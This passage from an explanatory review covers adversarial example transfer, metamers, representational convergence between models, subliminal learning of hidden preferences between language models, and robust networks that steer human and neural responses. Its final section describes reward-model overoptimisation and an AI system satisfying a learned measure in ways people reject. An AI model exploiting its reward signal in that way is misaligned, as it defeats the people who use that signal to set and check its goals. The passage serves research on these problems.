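Networks may also inherit the same quirks from shared training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied networks that try to recognise AI-made fakes, and found that transfer between two detectors depended strongly on how they were related. For one kind of attack, sharing a backbone (the general-purpose network a detector is built on) mattered more than sharing pretraining and training data, while for another the reverse was true. Fine-tuning for the detection task apparently did not erase sensitivities that came from pretraining.

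That study did not measure gradients or representations, so its causal explanation is an interpretation. Still, it illustrates the limit of triangulation, because a perturbation that fools two detectors may exploit a quirk of the fakes they both learned from.

### The same function in different coordinates

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) separated what networks compute from how they represent it. They compared attacks on the input with attacks that directly perturb a network's activations.

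Suppose that a network turns an image x into a list of H activations, φ(x), and outputs their weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks agree on every possible image, including every adversarial one. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

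Now add a perturbation δ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second network's output changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal only if the rotation happens not to change the effect of δ. For example, if the first network has activations (3, 1) and weights (1, 0), its output is 3. After a quarter turn, the second network has activations (−1, 3) and weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Subtracting 2 from the first activation in each network lowers the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second network's output at 3.

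If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network is most likely tiny. The most damaging perturbation of a given length points along w, and the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This ratio averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√H. For the 512 activations in the last layer of ResNet18, that is about 0.04. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound on the chance of a strong effect,

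P(|ratio| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−½(H − 1)t²)

which is below 1 in 10,000 for a ratio of 0.2. Half of all rotations even reverse the effect, so the attack would make the second network more confident in the right answer.

They then tested ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seeds, each with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another class. In some runs they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in others to the activations at one of four layers. They attacked one, three, five or seven networks at once, then tested the perturbation on networks they had not attacked.

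Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations also worked on the attacked networks but transferred little or not at all, apart from occasional partial success at the earliest layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much. Attacking more networks at once did not improve transfer.

The pixel budgets in this experiment ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about eight times the common limit of 8/255, and changes that large can add visible features of the new class. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about features that people cannot see, but it clearly shows that input attacks can transfer between networks even when activation attacks do not. In language models, too, activation attacks generally failed to transfer between independently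 developed models but did transfer between models fine-tuned from the same starting model.

An adversarial image that fools two networks is evidence that both respond alike to one particular change in the input, but not that their internal representations are alike. An activation attack can also fail to transfer between two representations with the same content. If one representation is a rotation of the other, both contain exactly the same information, and a researcher who knew the rotation Q could translate the attack.

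Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. A more informative test would estimate the best translation between two networks from one set of images, then check whether activation attacks translated this way work on another set. Success would suggest that the networks use the same information in the same way, but in different coordinates.

### How much sensitivity networks share

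A large enough change to an image can disrupt any network, so successful transfer doesn't show how similar two networks' sensitivities are. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured that similarity directly in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. For each pixel value in a photograph, they recorded whether raising it would noticeably increase a network's loss, noticeably decrease it, or do neither. They then calculated the cosine similarity between different networks' maps and averaged it over 100 photographs.

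They compared four standard ImageNet networks of very different designs, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, with four adversarially trained (robust) networks of the same designs. The similarity was near zero between standard networks and between standard and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust networks.

Transfer followed the same pattern, though rates were low in both groups. With a budget of 4/255, projected gradient descent fooled the standard ResNet-50 every time, but the resulting images fooled the other three standard networks only 2.8% of the time on average. Among robust networks, the average was 5.8%. The difference is larger than it looks because robust networks are hard to fool even directly. Dividing each transfer rate among the robust networks by the success rate of a direct attack on the same network gives an average of about 18%.

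Using the same design was not enough for transfer. Images made for the standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that all standard networks share one large set of non-human features, but they don't rule out a smaller overlap. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random patterns typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so an average of 0.03 would be ten times the chance level and still look like zero on a chart. The networks were also more varied than those in many transfer experiments. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer well between closely related standard networks, such as a smaller and a larger version of one design, which learn very similar features.

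Robust networks seem to share invariances as well as sensitivities. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared the last layer before the class scores in two ResNets and two VGG networks, an older design, on CIFAR-10. The ResNets shared many invariances when both had standard training or both had adversarial training. After adversarial training, networks of different designs also shared many.

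One explanation is that adversarial training rules out many of the patterns a standard network could use, leaving fewer available to robust networks. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that networks' internal mechanisms became more similar as robustness increased, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often. This is probably because their final classification layers had not converged. Ordinary measures of representational similarity did not consistently rise either.

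### Metamers for several networks at once

A metamer that matches several networks at once can only contain changes that all of them are invariant to. If the networks shared the same strange invariances, people would find this image as hard to recognise as a metamer for one network. If the invariances are mostly specific to each network, matching all of them would rule out distortions that a single network allows, and the image would be easier to recognise.

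Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with sets of three or four networks. Their search adjusted an image for ten steps to match the photograph's activations in one network, then did the same for the next, cycling through the set 4,000 times. They scored the resulting images by how often about 25 other networks assigned them the expected class.

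Late-stage metamers became recognisable when the set consisted of convolutional networks, whether standard or robust. The average late-stage score was 42%, compared with below 20% in most of the earlier experiments. This supports Feather and colleagues' view that standard convolutional networks have invariances of their own, and suggests that the differences all the networks ignore harm recognition less.

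The same method failed for vision transformers, which rely on self-attention. Standard transformers produced images that looked unnatural and that other networks could not recognise. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks still recognised them poorly. Transformers may share some invariances that convolutional networks lack, but the search may also work less well on them.

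Matching four networks also imposes about four times as many conditions on the image. The extra conditions could bring the image closer to the original photograph even if the networks had nothing special in common. A fair control would match the same number of activations in a single network. The scores also came from networks. Networks and people tend to recognise the same metamers, but a test with people would be better evidence about human perception.

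Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured on a continuous scale how well metamers transfer between model families. They fitted 80 image networks from 15 families, such as ResNet and DenseNet, to predict people's brain activity in two visual areas, V1 and hV4. They then made 9,000 metamers, each keeping the predicted brain activity of a whole family nearly unchanged, and tested them on the other families.

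An error of 0 means that a model predicts the same brain activity for the metamer as for the original, and an error of 1 is the average squared difference between its predictions for two unrelated images. The mean error was 0.09 for models in the family that a metamer was made for and 0.41 for models in other families. A metamer made for one family therefore usually still matches the original partly in another family, but much less closely. Fitting all the models to the same brain recordings may have made them more alike than the original networks, so 0.41 could understate how much those networks differ.

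### Why attacks transfer when metamers don't

A linear example shows how one partial overlap can produce both results. Suppose each of two networks computes a single weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and each network's weight vector has length 1. Let the cosine between the two vectors be 0.5, so the networks overlap but are far from identical.

An attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the direction that most affects the first network. The first sum moves by 0.5, and the second moves by

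0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The attack is half as effective on the second network, but that may still be enough to change its answer. A random change of the same length would typically move the second sum by only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009.

A metamer for the first network can differ from the original image in any way that leaves the first sum unchanged. Take a random difference of this kind with a length of 22.6, which is the typical distance between two images of random noise. Only the part of the second network's weights at right angles to the first can respond to it, and that part has a length of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. Because the difference spreads over 3,071 directions, the second sum typically moves by about

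22.6 × 0.87 / √3,071 ≈ 0.35

This difference is larger than the 0.25 from the attack. It is also 87% of 0.41, the typical difference in the second sum between two unrelated noise images, so hardly any of the match remains for the second network.

Adversarial examples can transfer between networks when metamers do not because an attack concentrates its small perturbation in a direction that both networks partly share. A moderate overlap is enough for part of the attack's effect to transfer. A metamer search constrains the image only in the directions that affect the first network and lets it vary freely in the rest, some of which affect the second. The metamer therefore transfers only if the second network is insensitive to nearly everything the first is insensitive to.

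On Ono and colleagues' squared scale, the linear example gives an error of 0.75, since 0.87² ≈ 0.75. Their measured error of 0.41 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.77. This is only a rough comparison, because real networks are not linear and compute thousands of quantities, but it shows that partial transfer of metamers is what one would expect from networks that only partly overlap.

### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

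Even if networks overlap only partly today, they might become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The main evidence is that better language models represent captions more like vision models represent the matching pictures.

Researchers measure the similarity between two models' representations on a fixed set of paired items, such as pictures and their captions. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall pattern of relations among the items. Local measures compare each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. If four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model have captions that are among the ten nearest to the picture's own caption in a language model, the overlap for that item is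 40%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise some of these scores. With n items and representations of d dimensions, the CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions.

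To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recalculated the highest score after each shuffle. The value τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time becomes the new zero point:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score and anything below τ counts as 0. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The linear CKA score correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A further analysis suggested that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

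Global convergence is still an open question. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not zero, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

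High similarity does not always come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA score of 0.86 for language models with random weights and 0.61 for trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging towards.

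Neither hypothesis implies that networks share non-human features. The scores come from natural pictures and captions, and people write captions about what they can see. A language model trained only on text has no access to patterns in a photograph that people can't see, so its agreement with a vision model more likely reflects visible content, such as dogs being more like wolves than like lorries.

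The scores also do not test for the differences that adversarial examples and metamers expose. Two networks could assign the same neighbours to every natural photograph and still ignore different things in artificial images, much as networks that predict brain activity equally well can have quite different metamers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similarity between models does not establish what their representations are about. Without some further criterion, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation of reality.

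### Signals that pass between related models

In the relabelling experiments, one network learned from another through patterns people could not see. Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After they removed any reference to the animal, a "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer it. The preference did not transfer between models that started from different random weights.

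A short calculation shows why shared starting weights should help. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how the model's outputs on the training text respond to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this gap changes the student's weights by αJᵀJΔ, where α is the step size, and

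Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so this guarantee does not hold for it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. They trained many teachers and students from two groups of models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The table gives the share of such students and, in brackets, their median percentage-point gain in the probability of naming the animal. "Training data" means data order for Pythia and the choice of text collection for OLMo.

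| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Same starting weights, different training data | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Different starting weights, same training data | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Both different | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

Transfer was by far strongest between copies of the same model. Shared starting weights clearly increased transfer in Pythia but gave no advantage in OLMo, where shared training data mattered slightly more. Weak transfer remained even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs.

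*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that this pattern arises because a preference corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Shifting a model's activations along its own direction reliably improves its predictions of the teacher's numbers, while a direction taken from another model helps less. Activation attacks fail between independently trained networks for much the same reason.

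Adversarial perturbations can carry a different kind of information from most subliminal signals. Networks of several designs learned something true about ordinary photographs from the relabelled images. When a model passes on a preference for elephants through numbers, the preference is unrelated to the numbers, and how well another model picks it up depends mainly on how closely the two models are related.

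Even so, the signal may be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept only the overall frequency of each number. These random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, and 5% to 36% between copies of the same OLMo model. Anyone could count how often each number appears, but those counts are most strongly associated with an elephant in a copy of the model that produced them.

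## Does adversarial training make representations human?

If networks see differently from people because they use features that people cannot see, adversarial training, which discourages the use of those features, should make a network see roughly as people do. Robust models have lower-dimensional classes and metamers that people recognise more easily, which is some evidence for this. They also share more of their sensitivities with one another, though they could be converging on something other than human vision.

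A more direct test is to use a model to select a change to a picture, then see whether people or animals respond to it as the model does.

### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran this test on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (ANN means artificial neural network). They attacked photographs of nine kinds of animal using four versions of ResNet50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine animals. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

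Most of the attacks had budgets of up to 30. A change of 30 is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, about 130, and people can still recognise the object after a random change of that size. But it is large for an adversarial example. Spread evenly over an image, it moves each of the 150,528 numbers by 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 11 times as much as in the panda example, so people can probably see that something has changed.

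Even at a budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on what people reported. Those from the network trained with a budget of 3 changed the reported animal about 90% of the time. This figure is ambiguous by itself, because someone who saw only a blur and guessed randomly among the nine animals would also miss the original 89% of the time.

The targeted attacks remove the ambiguity. With the same robust network and budget, people chose the attack's target 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal had no such effect within this range of budgets, and neither did targeted attacks by the ordinary network. The robust network's attacks also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time.

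Tramèr and colleagues had already shown, by turning an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple, that a change of this size can alter what people see. The new result is that a robust network can be used to find such changes automatically, for an arbitrary photograph and a chosen target, while a standard network of the same design cannot.

The match with people is incomplete. It took about twice the budget to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust network trained in the same way. At the largest of these budgets, people still gave an answer other than the target 40% of the time. Stronger adversarial training did not close the gap, since the network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less efficiently than the one trained with a budget of 3. Networks trained against attacks under the maximum norm were also significantly worse at steering people towards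 a target than those trained under the Euclidean norm.

### Steering neurons in the visual cortex

Several groups have used networks to steer individual sites in the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of three macaques, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. The experiment took two days:

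1. On the first day, record how about ten sites respond to thousands of natural images.
2. Overnight, fit a robust ResNet-50 to predict those responses.
3. Use gradient descent on new photographs to find changes that should raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others alone.
4. On the second day, show the monkey the original and altered photographs and compare the responses.

The altered photographs shifted activity in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. The intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. The network had predicted larger and more precise effects. Some of that shortfall may come from fitting the network to the sites, because efficiency also fell to a fifth of the prediction in simulations where units of the network replaced the monkey's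 neurons.

These alterations were nearly invisible to people. If a large change in IT activity can leave an image looking much the same, controlling neurons does not guarantee control over what someone sees. The researchers suggest that many different patterns of IT activity may correspond to a similar percept.

To test whether adversarial training matters, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted both networks to face-selective areas of IT cortex, and the two predicted responses to natural images about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, meant to move a site's activity gradually from low to high.

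In the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur. These averages cover only five sites in each animal. However, Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a wider study with five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer consistently steered neurons as intended.

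*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why two networks can predict a neuron equally well yet differ so much in how well they control it. It treats the fitted model as a weighted sum of image features, w · x. Predicting the response to a natural image only requires the sum to be right, but steering the neuron requires changing the image in the direction of w. Fine detail accounts for little of the variation between natural images, so a large error in its weight barely affects the predictions.

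Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature with a standard deviation of 1 across natural images. A model gives that feature the correct weight of 1, but wrongly gives a weight of 2 to an unrelated fine feature with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.995. Moving an image one unit in the direction of the model's weights raises the predicted response by √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. But it raises the coarse feature, and so the neuron's actual response, by only 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45, a fifth of the predicted effect.

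This model would still correctly predict the response to an image in which only the coarse feature had changed. Similarly, in the recordings, some networks whose own images fail to steer neurons can predict which images made with other networks will steer them.

Under the theory, robust networks may steer neurons better partly because they, like neurons, are insensitive to fine detail. This would be a weaker similarity than using the same features. Smoothing the standard network's perturbations and measuring how much of the gap between the standard and robust networks remained would help separate the two explanations.

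Work with human brain scans also favours robust models. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to existing scans of four people. Image changes too small for people to notice greatly altered the brain responses that standard models predicted, and changes made for one standard model often did not work on others. Changes made for robust models transferred better between models and looked more meaningful. But nobody showed the altered images to people in a scanner, so the experiment compares models with one another more than with the brain.

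Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) collected new brain scans to study hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, they built sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses. The robust network's predictions were substantially more accurate in every region of the auditory cortex that they tested. This difference did not appear with natural sounds.

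### Controversial stimuli

All these comparisons are between a robust model and a standard one, so they show which is closer to people or monkeys but not how close it is. A stricter test compares robust models with each other.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) provided the method in *Controversial stimuli*. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently put in different classes. If one model sees a 7 and the other a 3, they cannot both agree with a person, so every answer counts against at least one of them. To make such an image, a search starts from noise and changes the pixels to increase

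min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to class a for the image x, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that model B gives to class b. The smaller of the two numbers is high only when both models are confident. (The researchers used a slightly longer version for models that can detect several classes at once.)

Ordinary test photographs are poor at separating models because accurate models mostly agree on them. In an example from Golan and colleagues, models can agree even if one of them distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces left by the camera. Unlike an ordinary attack, controversial stimuli also don't require the researcher to assume a correct label in advance, because people supply the answer afterwards.

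Golan and colleagues had 60 people rate the presence of each CIFAR-10 class in controversial images and some natural ones, then compared how well seven models predicted the ratings. The best model had learned both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary classifiers, and on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the best model. But other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

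Pairs of robust networks often produced images in which people could not recognise anything. These images show that the networks differ from people, but not where the boundary between two recognisable classes lies, because a classifier never learns to separate dogs from meaningless patterns.

### A thousand images that split robust models

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. They used four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For each pair of classifiers and each ordered pair of classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other, an evolutionary search adjusted BigGAN's inputs until each classifier output its assigned class. They made three images for each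 combination of the six classifier pairs and the 56 ordered pairs of eight classes, for a total of 1,008 images.

Sixty participants each chose between the two classes for 168 images, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten participants judged each image. The table shows how well each predictor matched an individual participant's choice.

| Images | Predictor | Agreement with a person |
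|---|---|---|
| Made to split the classifier from another | ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| Made to split the classifier from another | ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Made to split the classifier from another | Swin-L | 49.3% |
| Made to split the classifier from another | ViT-B | 48.6% |
| The same images | Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |
| Made with the other three classifiers | Each of the four classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
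| All 1,008 | 17 further robust classifiers | 67.3% on average |
| All 1,008 | One other person | 81.3% on average |

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the low scores in the first four rows. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority choice among other people matched those answers about 93% of the time. When the strength of each classifier's preference was also considered, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people, but the transformers showed no significant match.

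The experiment's design guarantees that the classifiers match people's answers 50% of the time on average, so figures near 50% don't show that robust classifiers have learned nothing about human categories. Two classifiers label each image differently, and a person chooses between their two labels, so exactly one classifier matches the person's answer. The four figures in the table average exactly 50.0%.

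The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people best. One classifier might have matched people 87% of the time against each rival, with the other three evenly matched. Each of those three would then have scored 13% against the best classifier and 50% against the other two, or about 38% overall. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a classifier with human-like preferences would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came close to this, and people did not side with any classifier reliably more often than with its rivals.

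The 17 further classifiers give a better estimate of the general gap between robust models and people, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If robust models shared a single non-human way of sorting objects, they should have agreed with each other more. But the images may exaggerate this disagreement, because Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which classifiers of similar designs disagreed.

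Differences also appear on images that nobody selected this way. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies where robust models still differed from people in which images they got wrong.

### How steering and disagreement fit together

A robust model can be sensitive to changes that matter to people and still have different decision boundaries from theirs. As a simple linear example, suppose a person calls an image x a lion if u · x is positive and a frog otherwise, while two models use v₁ and v₂ in place of u. All three vectors have length 1, and v₁ and v₂ each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with u.

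A step of length 1 along v₁, which is the best way to push the first model towards "lion", also raises the person's score by 0.7. The first model is therefore good at steering people. But a search for an image that the first model calls a lion and the second a frog moves along v₁ − v₂, and its effect on the person is

u · (v₁ − v₂) = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0

The search cancels out exactly what both models share with the person, so the person's answer depends on other things in the image and agrees with each model half the time.

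The result would also be zero if both cosines were 0.95, so chance-level agreement does not show how far the models are from people. On random images spread evenly in all directions, a model with a cosine of 0.7 would disagree with the person about 25% of the time, and a model at 0.95 about 10% of the time. Images selected for disagreement severely test whether a model's boundaries are the same as people's, but they do not measure its typical error rate.

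Adversarial training constrains a model only near its training images, so there is little reason to expect its category boundaries to match people's on a hybrid of a frog and a lorry. Yet people sort many such hybrids consistently.

The studies also used different models. Gaziv and colleagues influenced human answers most with networks trained under the Euclidean norm, while all 21 classifiers in the November 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues were trained under the maximum norm, which had produced weaker steering. Networks trained under the Euclidean norm might do better on controversial images. Repeating the 2026 experiment with the 2023 networks from Gaziv and colleagues would test this.

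### Robust accuracy in 2026

Another possibility is that today's robust models are not robust enough, and that their boundaries will become more human as the models improve. Most comparisons of robustness use RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) examined the 186 robust models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The last column of the table compares each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

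| Dataset and attack budget | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

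The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the maximum norm classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% without an attack. On ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues used four classifiers to make their images, and the best of these classified 62.3% of a sample of 1,000 photographs correctly under attack.

The lost accuracy fits the view that ordinary networks gain accuracy from real but fragile features, though robust models' need for more capacity could also explain some of the loss. In two of the settings, Bunzel found a robust model that was about 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so the loss varies with design and training method.

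Larger models and more computing power have helped, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. It also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Since then, the record has risen by only about four points.

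*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached a similar conclusion from 238 training runs. According to its formulas, which account for model size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial images added to that data, 2024 methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on CIFAR-10. A better choice of model size matched the previous record with 20% less computation, so the forecast depends on the training method as well as the hardware.

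Higher robust accuracy might not make a classifier's boundaries more like humans'. Among the 17 further classifiers, agreement with humans did not correlate significantly with robustness, size or accuracy on ordinary photographs (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). This is weak evidence because, with so few models, an observed correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. But accuracy under attack varied widely, from 39% to 61%, and the more robust classifiers showed no clear advantage in agreement with humans.

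Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers differently, so that they also learn what images of each class look like. This gives them some guidance about unusual images far from the training photographs, which adversarial training does not provide. Models of this kind did best in Golan and colleagues' experiments, and classifiers built from text-to-image generators have since shown a human-like preference for shape and made errors similar to people's. It is still unknown whether they also draw more human-like boundaries between ImageNet classes.

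## What the evidence means for aligning AI systems

A classifier whose boundaries differ from people's will mislabel some odd pictures. Such errors matter more when a learned classifier is used to set another AI system's goal. Companies already train language models this way. People grade a model's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the grades, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

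Alignment researchers worry that a system could satisfy the learned measure in ways people would reject, much as a network can classify a metamer as a dog when people see noise. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when its inputs change, when an adversary writes a worst-case prompt or when the reward signal is wrong.

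### Searching against a learned measure

Zack Davis argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function can judge actions correctly on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. For example, suppose a system considers n random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's score equals its true value, except that one plan in 10,000 gets a score of 10 regardless of its value.

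| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a misjudged plan | Average measured score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 7.74 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

This measure would be 99.99% accurate in a test on random plans. It helps a moderate search find better plans, but a very large search does no better than picking a plan at random, even though the measured score keeps improving.

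Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall with language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the large one's score first rose and then fell. Because the large reward model was itself a trained network, the experiment shows that optimisation exploits differences between two reward models, but not how far either is from human judgement.

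Some uses of a learned model involve no such search. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic faces, whereas a programmer writing rules by hand might forget the nostrils. Optimists hope AI systems will learn human values just as completely. One reply to the essay was that a generator only has to produce more of what it learned from, so nobody should expect strange edge cases.

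Asking a generator for an output with an extremely high reward is different, because its training data may contain no such outputs. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰ random runs of a video game gets past the first boss. A million random training runs will almost certainly include no successful ones, so if someone asks the model for one, its output will depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

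A strong search would be less dangerous if learned concepts matched human ones even on unusual inputs. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect some agreement. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same useful summaries of the world they share.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses a tree as an example. The exact positions of the tree's molecules don't predictably affect anything far away, because noise in the air between drowns out their effects. The concept "tree" leaves out such details and keeps the information that helps predict things far away. A system with limited memory needs summaries like this to make good predictions, whatever its design. Wentworth points out that many networks represent trees simply, with a single neuron or a direction in their activations.

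Human values are a harder case. Wentworth suggested that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values. Wentworth later narrowed the claim to the things people value and was agnostic about whether values themselves are a natural abstraction.

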